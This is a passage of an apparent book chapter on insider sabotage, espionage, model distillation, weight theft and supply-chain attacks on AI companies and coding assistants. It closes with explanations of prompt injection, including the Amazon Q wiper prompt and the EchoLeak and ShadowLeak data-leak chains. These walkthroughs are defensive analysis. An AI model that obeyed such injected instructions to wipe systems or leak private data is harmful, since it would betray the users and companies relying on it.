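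Publishing the prompts was only a partial remedy, because a published prompt may not contain all of a chatbot's instructions. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. The published prompt included a recently added line telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well supported. In its apology, however, xAI blamed a different set of instructions, which had reached Grok for 16 hours through another piece of code.

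### What happens after a dismissal

Tian lost his access after colleagues found the tampering, and nobody has said whether the person who changed Grok's prompt lost their job. Better evidence of sabotage following a dismissal comes from ordinary computing, where prosecutors have reconstructed several cases almost minute by minute.

Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers who had pleaded guilty in 2015 to crimes including unauthorised access to State Department computers, later worked for a Washington contractor that supplied software to more than 45 US federal agencies. According to an indictment that the US Justice Department announced in December 2025, the company dismissed both brothers on 18 February that year and cut off Sohaib's access but missed Muneeb's account. Prosecutors allege that Muneeb connected to the company's systems within minutes and went on to delete about 96 databases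 of government information. About a minute after deleting one that belonged to the Department of Homeland Security, he allegedly asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs.

Davis Lu, a software developer for a company in Ohio, prepared his sabotage while he still worked there. After a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and access, he planted code that crashed the company's servers. He also wrote a kill switch, a program that would lock out other users if his own account was ever disabled. When the company dismissed him on 9 September 2019 and cancelled his account, the kill switch locked out thousands of people around the world almost immediately. A jury convicted Lu in March 2025, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison that August.

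The engineer in the New Jersey case still worked for the company he attacked. Daniel Rhyne looked after core computer systems for an industrial company based in the state. In November 2023, prosecutors said, he used an administrator's account to schedule tasks on the company's network. Some deleted other administrators' accounts and changed the passwords of about 300 users, and others were set to shut down servers over the following days. Employees then received an email demanding 20 bitcoin, worth around $750,000 at the time. Rhyne wanted money, as outside extortionists do, but he already had access to the network. A federal court sentenced him in 2026.

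Sabotage can also come months after someone leaves, so an employer that watches its systems carefully for only a week after a departure can miss it. Sudhish Ramesh, an engineer, resigned from the technology company Cisco in April 2018. About five months later he got into the company's cloud computing account and deleted 456 virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run on rented hardware. More than 16,000 accounts on Cisco's WebEx Teams service went down, some for up to two weeks. Cisco spent about $1.4 million in staff time on repairs and refunded more than $1 million to customers.

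### Forty-nine earlier cases

These four cases attracted attention partly because they were dramatic. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined a larger set of 49 cases from 1996 to 2002 in which insiders had sabotaged computer systems in critical sectors such as banking, telecommunications and government. Researchers from the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University used case records and interviews to document both how each attack worked and how the insider had behaved beforehand.

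In 92 per cent of the 49 cases, a specific event or series of events triggered the attack. Dismissal was the most common trigger, ahead of disputes with the employer and demotions or transfers. Revenge was a motive in 84 per cent of cases. Former employees and contractors carried out 59 per cent of the attacks. Just under half of them had been dismissed, so dismissed staff account for only about 14 of the 49 cases. Another 38 per cent of the former staff had resigned. A company that cancels access promptly after dismissals but slowly after resignations therefore leaves a large group of former staff with access.

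Most of the saboteurs had held technical jobs with administrator powers, and most attacks were remote. Fewer than half of the saboteurs still had authorised access when they attacked. The others got in through accounts they had secretly created, colleagues' passwords, shared passwords and similar gaps, so cancelling their official accounts and collecting their door keys would not have stopped them.

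The warning signs are harder to use. Four in five saboteurs had worried people at work, for example by arguing with colleagues or failing to turn up, and 62 per cent had planned the attack in advance. But the researchers studied only saboteurs, with no comparison group of employees who quarrelled with colleagues and then did no harm, and there must be far more of those. As with the shop's test for deliberately poor work, acting on such signs would catch more innocent people than saboteurs. A manager can reasonably treat a bitter dispute as a reason to check someone's access, since that does the person little harm, but it isn't much of a reason to accuse anyone.

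The sample also leaves out sabotage that nobody recognised, because the researchers could study only attacks that had been discovered and had a known perpetrator. They found that most victims noticed because a system had visibly gone wrong or stopped working. Sabotage that made a model come out of training slightly worse would probably not have entered such a sample.

### Access that outlives an account

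AI gives former employees some new ways to keep access, mostly because so much of the work runs without a person present. Suppose the online shop from earlier dismisses the engineer who built its refund assistant. The shop disables her login and collects her laptop that afternoon, but the assistant keeps working because it doesn't log in as her. It uses an API key, a long password that one program uses to identify itself to another. Anyone with a copy of that key can do whatever the assistant can do, and the engineer may well have a copy if she pasted the key into the settings herself.

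Such keys can stay valid long after someone reports a problem. Krebs (2025), in *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs*, describes an xAI employee who accidentally published a key to the company's private models. A security firm warned the employee, but the key still worked almost two months later, even though the company had good reason to revoke it. A dismissed engineer's key is easier to overlook because it hasn't been published.

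Scheduled jobs are another gap. The shop might retrain its assistant every Sunday on new customer conversations, using a job the engineer set up a year ago. If the job also collects examples from an online folder she controls, she can poison the assistant from home without logging in to the shop's systems. The job could also contain a condition, like the one in Lu's program, that triggers damage once her name disappears from the staff directory. Neither problem will show up if the shop checks only for logins by former staff.

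The third gap is a key shared by a whole team, often for a rented GPU cluster or a store of training data. Six people may know the key and a dozen programs may depend on it. Replacing it means updating every program at once, and any program that is missed will stop working. Managers who have been through this are tempted to leave the old key in place, especially when the person leaving seems friendly.

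Even a careful company will probably miss something if it has to find all of an engineer's access by hand. The Akhters' employer allegedly missed one account. If an engineer had 20 separate forms of access and the company had a 95 per cent chance of finding each one, the chance of missing at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

Companies can shorten the search by listing keys, agents and scheduled jobs as they create them and naming a current employee as the owner of each. When the owner leaves, the system should pause the job until someone else has read it and taken it over. Keys that expire after an hour, with new ones issued only to approved programs, are better still, because a copy that the engineer took home would be useless by the evening. However, short-lived keys require a reliable service to issue them, and that service becomes a valuable target.

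### Review, logs and removal of access

Two-person review prevents anyone from making an important change alone. One engineer proposes the change, a second reads and approves it, and the system blocks it without that approval. The block matters most, because without it people can bypass the review. xAI already had a review process in May 2025, but somebody was able to change Grok's prompt without going through it. If the servers had accepted only prompts approved by a second person, the change would have required an accomplice or an inattentive reviewer.

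Review would also have made Lu's kill switch difficult to plant, because its purpose was obvious from the code, which checked whether Lu's own account was still active. Reviewing the Goku project's code would have done little, because the alleged changes were in a library the project used. The team would have had to review and lock the whole container. In the Akhters' and Rhyne's cases, the rule would need to cover administrators' commands as well as code. A system could require a second approval for deleting a database or disabling several administrators at once. These operations are rare enough that the delay should be tolerable. The system would also need an emergency route for nights and weekends that alerts several people whenever anybody uses it.

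A change log records who changed what and when, so it can help stop repeated sabotage even though it can't prevent the first act. At ByteDance, the login records led investigators to one person within a day of the first discovery. If the system had automatically compared the containers and logged every alteration, the team might have had that lead in spring. The log has to be kept where administrators can't edit it, such as on a separate system that accepts new entries and refuses deletions. Someone with an administrator's powers may try to tamper with the log first, as Muneeb Akhter's alleged question to the AI tool illustrates.

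Removing access promptly would have mattered most in the Akhter and Ramesh cases. The Akhters' access needed to be removed before their dismissal meeting, because even a few minutes' delay was too long. Cisco had five months to remove Ramesh's. Removing access would not have stopped Rhyne, who was still an employee, and it triggered Lu's program. Before dismissing a developer, an employer should therefore check that person's scheduled jobs and recent code, and make sure there are working backups the developer can't reach. This takes time, and an employee who notices the search may guess what is coming, so someone outside the immediate team should do it.

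Tian says that he lost his access soon after the company discovered him, but restricting it earlier would have been more useful. An intern on one project rarely needs to log in to another project's machines, and blocking those logins would have protected Goku from anyone in his position, whatever their motive. Research teams often share machines freely because it saves time, and this usually does no harm.

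None of these controls works well against the people in charge. Review depends on the reviewer being free to refuse, and an employee may not feel free to refuse a change their boss has asked for. If someone senior at xAI did want the May instruction in Grok's prompt, two-person review would have added a second approval without stopping the change.

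## Spying on AI companies and copying their models

Spying may never be discovered, because the owner still has everything the spy copied, whereas sabotage usually comes to light because something stops working. Only the cases that somebody noticed reach court, and no jury has yet heard the most prominent one from 2026.

### A recorder behind the television

On 30 September 2026, staff at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in a San Francisco conference room. Executives used the room to meet one another, government officials and business partners. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI concluded that somebody had hidden the device in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier. On 9 October the FBI arrested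 Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025. OpenAI fired him, and he has pleaded not guilty. Nothing that follows about him has been proved.

Gioino (2026), in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, describes the device, which OpenAI called "sophisticated", as a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a memory card. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI fires Saudi employee accused of planting a bug*, reports that OpenAI said it used its own AI models to work out where the device had come from. No footage shows who installed it, because the room had no camera at the time. Other cameras recorded Alfozan near the room on ten days in September, including for about four hours on the 28th, the day somebody compiled the device's software. By 5 October the room had a camera, which filmed him looking behind the television that day. Security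 staff also searched a bag he had left in a printer room that day and found his wallet, his ID and a second board from the same manufacturer.

Prosecutors also rely on questions asked of AI tools. They say that in August and September Alfozan asked an internal OpenAI assistant where the company's leaders and outside partners held their meetings, and that a chatbot account linked to his wife then received prompts about building and hiding a recorder. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) adds that some of these prompts allegedly contained the unique network address of the device OpenAI found. That would connect the account to the device, but prosecutors still have to show who wrote the prompts. They say the account shared several identifiers with Alfozan's own. His wife has not been charged.

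Alfozan faces one count of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. That the charge covers attempts could matter, because nobody has shown that the device recorded anything. OpenAI copied the memory card but could not recover or decrypt any files. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

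### What the two sides say about Saudi Arabia

*Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026) reports that prosecutors made claims well beyond the charge when they argued against bail. They said Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried several times to recruit him for an AI venture. He also had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. His wife and baby son left the day after his arrest, on a ticket that prosecutors say a Saudi military official booked and paid for.

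The defence has ordinary explanations for the travel. Alfozan's lawyers say he bought the family's tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, so they could spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia. The military official was his wife's brother-in-law, who works for the Saudi navy and booked her flight in a personal capacity, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). The lawyers also say anybody could work in the conference room, while prosecutors say Alfozan had no authority to enter it. In a filing quoted in Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), prosecutors leave open whether his motive was to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government or both.

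It is harder to tell whether Alfozan stole trade secrets. Prosecutors say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that prosecutors also say his personal computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of conversations at OpenAI from throughout September, many of which discuss possible trade secrets. His lawyers replied that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent.

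Both could be accurate, since a recording that mentions a secret doesn't show what its owner meant to do with it. But if the recordings cover all of September, most of them are older than the device behind the television, so somebody made them another way.

Judge Alex Tse refused bail on 19 October, troubled by the Saudi consulate's offer to cover a bond of any size. On 24 November he allowed Alfozan's release with an ankle monitor and a $1 million bond. Alfozan was to pay half and three long-standing friends were to guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes Tse as saying, "There is no spy story that we’re talking about right now." On 25 November prosecutors asked for an order returning Alfozan to custody, and KQED's *Federal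 Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that they were due to argue for it on 3 December.

The trial should begin on 20 January 2027. Constantin (2026), in *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January*, reports that Judge Vince Chhabria set the date after the defence asked for a speedy trial, and that he worried the defence was not getting all the evidence it should.

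### The Google engineer

A year earlier, Chhabria had presided over the similar trial of Linwei Ding, a Chinese-born software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. Ding was accused of trade-secret theft and economic espionage (Swift and Miller, 2025, *Former Google engineer accused of stealing AI secrets faces US trial*). To prove trade-secret theft, prosecutors must show that the accused meant to benefit somebody other than the owner, while for economic espionage they must show that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents.

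Ding took more than 2,000 pages about the supercomputers on which Google trains its AI, including the design of its chips and the software that coordinates thousands of them. The files did not include a model, so a rival with these documents would still have to train its own, but it could do so more cheaply and then use the same knowledge to train the next one.

According to the indictment, Google logged transfers of its files, so Ding copied their text into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into new documents and uploaded those to a personal account. He began in May 2022. In early December 2023 Google noticed a further upload. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement saying that he had deleted the files. Google did not learn until the end of that month that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the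 head of a start-up. It then checked his older activity and found the earlier uploads. It also found that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the door of a US office while Ding was in China, so that he seemed to be at work.

The monitoring eventually produced an alert, but Google accepted an innocent explanation for it. The company changed its mind after learning something about Ding's life outside work. A better system might compare the contents of outgoing documents with confidential ones, whatever the format. That would have caught copied text, but not photographs of the screen.

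At trial, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets and that prosecutors were turning Google's staff rules into criminal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that they said in closing that no evidence showed he intended to use the documents to help his start-up or the Chinese government. The jury convicted him on seven counts of each crime on 29 January 2026.

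### Copying a model by asking it questions

Ding needed a job at Google, but a company that only wants a model's abilities may be able to get many of them from outside, through distillation. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation becomes an attack when an outsider does it against the owner's terms.

Suppose a rival wants to copy the online shop's refund assistant. It writes thousands of customer messages that cover the cases it cares about, such as lost parcels and late returns, then sends them to the assistant and saves the replies. It throws out the bad replies, perhaps by having another model grade them. It then trains its own model, known as the student, to produce the remaining replies when given the same messages. After testing the student, the rival goes back to the assistant for more examples of the cases the student handles badly.

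In the training step, the student assigns a probability to each word of the saved reply, given the message and the words so far. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the penalty for the whole reply is

−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

If the assistant wrote "refund" at a point where the student gave that word a probability of 0.1, the word adds 2.3 to the penalty. The training program adjusts the student's numbers to bring the penalty down. Once the student gives "refund" a probability of 0.9, the word adds only 0.1. After enough examples, the student tends to answer new messages much as the assistant would.

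The owner of a model can distil it more efficiently than an outsider. The owner sees the probability of every possible word at each step, for instance that "refund" was only slightly more likely than "replacement". An outsider usually sees only the word the model produced, and needs more examples to learn the same thing.

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese developers of large-scale distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had together held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the accounts reached Claude through resellers. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly wanted Claude's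 skill at programming and using software tools. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out its reasoning step by step and to grade other answers, which can supply feedback for further training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within a day.

Distillation doesn't need a great deal of data. In 2025 DeepSeek published several small models made by training existing ones on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its own large model. By that standard, even DeepSeek's relatively small share of 150,000 answers would be a useful addition, and 13 million would be more than enough for a serious attempt at distillation.

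Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. A limit on each account would therefore have inconvenienced honest customers and done little to stop the copying. Anthropic says it instead looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, matching timing and large numbers of similar prompts aimed at one skill. Developers can also hide or shorten a model's written reasoning so that a copier learns less from each answer, but this makes the model less useful to customers who want to check its work.

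Anthropic said it used internet addresses and other details of the requests to trace some accounts to particular researchers. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust. Anthropic also competes with all three companies and has long argued for tighter limits on selling AI chips to China, as it did again in the same post. The accusation could still be true, and its figures are specific enough to embarrass Anthropic if wrong. The post contained no reply from the accused companies. In 2025, DeepSeek's researchers responded to a similar charge from OpenAI by saying they had not deliberately trained their R1 model on OpenAI's answers, though text from the web might have included some.

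### What stolen weights add

A distilled copy can do the tasks its maker asked the original model about, but it may be much worse than the original at other tasks. Someone who steals the weights gets the full model, including abilities that nobody has tested for.

A thief who has the weights can also change the model, and a short round of further training can remove its refusals altogether. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that distilled copies may lack the original's safeguards too, but a distiller has to get answers out of a model that refuses some requests. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, point out that theft takes a model out of its developer's control entirely. The developer can't see what the thief does with the copy or ban the thief, as it could ban a customer who misused the model on its servers.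 The thief can also work out white-box attacks on the copy in private and then use them on the original.

AI companies keep their strongest models internal for weeks or months before release, and outsiders cannot distil them during that time because they have no access. Anthropic, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to Delaney and colleagues. Some staff may also have versions without the usual safety filters, for research. An insider could steal an internal model before any customer had heard of it. But Delaney and colleagues think an outside hacker would probably find an internal model no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder.

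A thief who steals a large model's weights still needs expensive chips to run it, and the stolen model starts to fall behind as soon as the developer trains a better one. The weights also don't show how the developer produced them. To learn that, a rival would want documents like Ding's or recordings of researchers' meetings.

### Insiders who work for a state

Model weights are so large that a company can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves its machines. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. At a gigabyte per second, a thief can copy the file in about 17 minutes. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to a megabyte per second, the copy takes more than 11 days, during which somebody may notice. The limit does little to protect documents. Ding's 2,000 pages might come to 20 megabytes, which would take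 20 seconds to copy.

Anthropic announced such a limit in May 2025, among more than 100 security measures for its Claude Opus 4 model. Another measure required two people to approve access to the weights. The company said it had designed these protections against criminals and most insiders, but it excluded sophisticated insiders and those working for a state from the standard's scope. RAND, a US research institute, places state operations of this kind near the top of its scale of attackers (see "Building a threat model for a driverless supply truck").

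OpenAI's own safety framework calls for safeguards that withstand malicious people both inside and outside the company. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun keeping some technology on computers with no internet connection, checking fingerprints at certain doors and restricting each project to staff who needed to know about it. Fourteen months later its staff found a recorder in an executive conference room. The measures protect files, and may well have done so here, since OpenAI found no sign that weights were missing, but they do much less to protect conversations. For that, a company has to search its meeting rooms, keep unknown devices out of their equipment and perhaps lock a room that staff are used to entering freely.

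These defences are hard to assess because a full public description would help attackers. Delaney and colleagues suggest that developers send regulators a confidential report on insider threats, covering how many people have each level of access, how the company vets them and what its monitoring has found. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already commits its signatories to protect against insiders. Laws in California and New York require large developers to publish how they manage risks from internal use of their models, but let the developers decide how good the protection should be.

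On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. The timing makes sense for security, because nobody can steal weights that don't exist yet, and it's easier to rebuild a cluster's protections before a months-long training run than during one. However, six weeks is short for this kind of work, and the company's existing models need protecting in the meantime. The delay also won't do much to reduce the risk from staff, because vetting them and limiting their access is ongoing work.

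### Three departures at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the day after staff found the recorder, news broke that OpenAI had parted with two safety researchers and a research programme manager. No report connects the two events. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* that the three allegedly gave company information, including some about how OpenAI builds its systems, to an outside group that tests AI models. OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. The researchers deny wrongdoing, according to the headline of an earlier report that Bot Mutiny links to.

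The public can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not named the group or said what its testers learned. Details of how a system works could help testers find dangerous behaviour they would otherwise miss. The same details could help a competitor if the testers stored them carelessly. Around the same time, OpenAI backed a plan under which outside groups would test its models earlier. If employees conclude that they can lose their jobs for helping a tester, testers will get only the information that the company chooses to give them.

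In 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher it accused of leaking. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a safety planning document with three outside researchers for comment, and that he had earlier warned the board that the company was poorly protected against foreign spies. OpenAI said his warnings were not the reason he left.

The law covers only part of this problem. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act protects employees responsible for safety who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also give them a way to report anonymously. A federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime. Neither list of recipients includes a private testing group, so a researcher who thinks the testers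 are missing something important can safely tell a government official but may have no protection for telling the testers.

A company could close much of that gap by agreeing in advance what testers may see, and by naming somebody outside the product teams who can approve requests for more access within a day or two. An employee who asked would have a record of permission, and one who sent out chip designs without asking would have little excuse. The people who hunt for leaks should also be kept out of the anonymous reporting channel. Otherwise the logs kept to catch spies will identify whistleblowers too.

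### Why nationality is a poor test

A security manager who responds to cases like Ding's and Alfozan's by watching everybody from a particular country would be treating a whole group as suspects. Critics made that complaint about a similar effort, the US Justice Department's China Initiative, which looked for economic spies between 2018 and 2022. Several prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin collapsed. The department dropped the programme after this criticism, and the official who ended it said it had created a harmful perception of bias.

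Watching only employees from a country that spies on the company would work poorly, even if they were much more likely to be spies. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, 500 of them from such a country. Suppose also that one in 1,000 of that group is a spy, compared with one in 10,000 of the other employees. The expected number of spies is then 0.5 in the group and 0.45 outside it. The company would put about 500 people under suspicion, nearly all of them innocent, and still miss almost half of the spies. Some of the innocent employees would probably leave, which matters because AI companies recruit heavily from abroad.

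A person's nationality can also change without anything else relevant about them changing. Alfozan had lived in the United States for 15 years and studied at MIT and Berkeley. The FBI arrested him weeks before he was due to interview for US citizenship. If he had become a citizen before his arrest, a rule about foreign nationals would no longer have applied to him.

A company can instead apply the same rules to everyone and focus on what people can access and what they do. An engineer on a product team doesn't need to enter an executive conference room, wherever he was born. Asking an internal assistant where executives meet is a weaker sign of spying, because most people who ask are probably trying to find a meeting. If someone with no business there asks repeatedly, that might justify checking the room before anyone confronts the person.

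Companies can also reasonably ask staff about outside work. Ding was running a start-up in China while he worked for Google, and CNBC described Alfozan as a venture partner in a Saudi investment firm. Many engineers advise or invest in other companies, and the great majority aren't spies. A rule requiring all staff to declare such roles each year would apply equally to an American with a start-up in Texas and a Saudi with a fund in Riyadh. It would also have made Ding disclose his company or lie about it in writing, giving Google something to check long before the conference in Beijing.

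## Criminal attacks on coding assistants and AI agents

Criminals seldom need to work at a company to rob it, because they can often get in through software that its staff installed and whose code nobody there has read. Programmers who work with AI install a lot of this software, including coding assistants, which write code and run commands on the programmer's own computer. That computer usually also holds passwords and keys for the company's other systems.

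### A wiping prompt in Amazon Q

Amazon Q is a coding assistant that programmers can add to Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. Amazon keeps the extension's code in a public repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where anyone can propose a change. An outsider proposed a change on 13 July 2025. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), this person later told the news site 404 Media that Amazon had handed over "admin credentials on a silver platter".

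According to *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, its automated build system used a GitHub access token with more permissions than it needed. An outsider used that token to add code to the repository, and Amazon shipped the code to customers in version 1.84.0 on 17 July.

JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) explains that the added code started Amazon's command-line assistant and gave it a prompt in English asking for commands to wipe the computer and the owner's cloud resources. The prompt described this as cleaning and listed cloud storage, servers and user accounts among the things to delete, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025). The attacker didn't have to work out how to do this on each victim's machine, because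 coding assistants are good at that sort of task.

A syntax error kept the code from running, and Amazon said no customer resources were affected. The extension had more than 964,000 installations, but that total goes back to its launch, so the bad version may have reached far fewer people. The bad version was available for about a week. TechRepublic's *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* reports that Amazon acknowledged the problem on 23 July and released a clean version the next day.

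Amazon learned of the change from outside security researchers. It first said in its notice only that somebody had "attempted" an unapproved modification, then admitted in a later version that malicious code had gone out to customers. According to CyberInsider, the attacker claimed to be exposing "AI security theater". That would fit a prompt that was never meant to run, but the prompt could also have failed because a criminal made a typing mistake. Either way, an attacker who wanted money could have used the same token.

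### LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a free package that lets a program use more than 100 language models through one interface. Developers install it from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, 15 to 20 million times a week, mostly because other AI tools install it automatically.

A criminal group called TeamPCP attacked LiteLLM through Trivy, a program that scans software for weaknesses. The group had been moving from one software project to another, and Datadog Security Labs lists Trivy among its earlier victims. LiteLLM's build system downloaded the latest version of Trivy every time it ran. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains that the scanner ran in the same environment as the passwords for publishing new releases. The tampered scanner could read those passwords, and on 24 March 2026 the attackers used them to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI.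 They never changed LiteLLM's public source code, so nobody could have found the malware by reviewing that code.

The malware searched each computer for cloud credentials, database passwords and other keys, then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. In the second version, it ran whenever Python started, even if the user never used LiteLLM.

This design led to the malware's discovery. An engineer at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research tools, was using an AI code editor with a plugin that installed LiteLLM without the engineer requesting it. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the malware started Python, which started the malware again, until the multiplying copies crashed the machine. The engineer traced the cause with the help of another AI coding assistant, and the company reported the malware to PyPI.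 Without this bug, the theft might have continued for much longer.

LiteLLM and PyPI disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes, including one hour and 19 minutes before anyone reported the problem. PyPI's figure is more believable. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, and developers normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, there would be only 68,000 downloads of all versions in 40 minutes, and more than half of those would normally be requests for a specific older version.

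People who had asked for an older version were safe, as were users of LiteLLM's official ready-made server image. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the security firm CloudSEK found the attackers had collected secrets from more than 2,500 organisations. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed that it was among the companies affected. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports a class action covering more than 40,000 people. A second criminal group, Lapsus$, claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data, but Mercor did not confirm this when The Record asked. If the files include AI companies' training methods, criminals who were stealing passwords may also have obtained trade secrets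 that spies spend years trying to get.

TeamPCP used stolen passwords to tamper with more tools, which stole more passwords. In August 2026 Australian police charged two men with a combined 14 offences over their alleged membership of the group, according to Martin (2026) in *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*.

Two months later, somebody broke into LiteLLM again by another route. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the break-in to a file the company had published by accident in May. The file contained the master key to an experimental platform for running AI agents. Staff removed the file but never cancelled the key, and on 10 October an attacker used it. The platform's agents only needed to propose changes to code, but the token they used belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub account. That token gave the attacker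 control of all the company's code and a way to collect tokens belonging to two more engineers.

A new LiteLLM release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. That week the company had relaxed the rule to release fixes faster, so any engineer could approve a release that another had started. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it. Wang admits that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the stricter rule anyway, though that would have made the attack easier to notice.

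The malicious October version stayed on PyPI for about two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was checking which AI models could be run with stolen Amazon credentials. Criminals use such credentials to run models at the victim's expense, a practice called LLMjacking.

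PyPI recommends refusing any package less than three days old, which would have kept out all three malicious LiteLLM versions. This also delays urgent security fixes by three days unless the company makes an exception for them. Somebody also has to examine new packages during those three days, or any malware will still be there when the wait ends.

### Why a model follows a stranger's instructions

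In both cases the attackers had to change the software itself. Prompt injection doesn't require this, because the attacker only needs to get text into the model's input.

Database programmers once had a similar problem. A customer could type part of a database command into a website's name field, and a badly written site would run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the customer's text to the database separately, so the database never runs that text as a command.

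A language model has no such separation, because it receives everything as one run of text. Markers show where each part begins, but they are part of that text too. The model has only learned from examples to give some parts more authority than others, and nothing in the software forces it to do so. People include a document so that it will affect what the model writes, but the document can also affect what the model does next.

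Developers can't solve this by telling the model to ignore every instruction in a document. Suppose a customer emails the online shop: "Please cancel the blue coat and send the refund to my new card." The email is data, but it is also an instruction that the shop may want its assistant to carry out. Whether the assistant should do so depends on who sent the email and what that person is entitled to ask for. Developers train models to judge this better, but an attacker can keep rewording the request until the model judges wrongly.

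### From an email to a leak

The best-known example is EchoLeak, a flaw that the security company Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. Copilot is an assistant that can search a company's emails and files to answer an employee's questions. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks the attack down into several features, each with an ordinary use.

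The attacker first sends an employee an email containing instructions meant for Copilot. The employee doesn't have to open it. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with other material that seems relevant, including the company's private information. The instructions tell Copilot to find something sensitive and write it into a web address on a server the attacker controls. When the software processes the answer, it requests that address automatically, and the attacker can read the secret in the server's log.

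Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers did not need to install anything, and said it knew of no attacks on them that had used it. An attack using an earlier flaw in the same product, which *Trust No AI* (2024) describes, also started with an email and ended with private data in a link. The victim had to click that link, which gave them a last chance to notice the attack, whereas EchoLeak required no click.

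Researchers found a related flaw, ShadowLeak, in a ChatGPT research tool connected to Gmail. The request carrying the private data came from OpenAI's servers instead of the user's computer, so a company monitoring its own network might not have seen it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no evidence of a campaign against real users.

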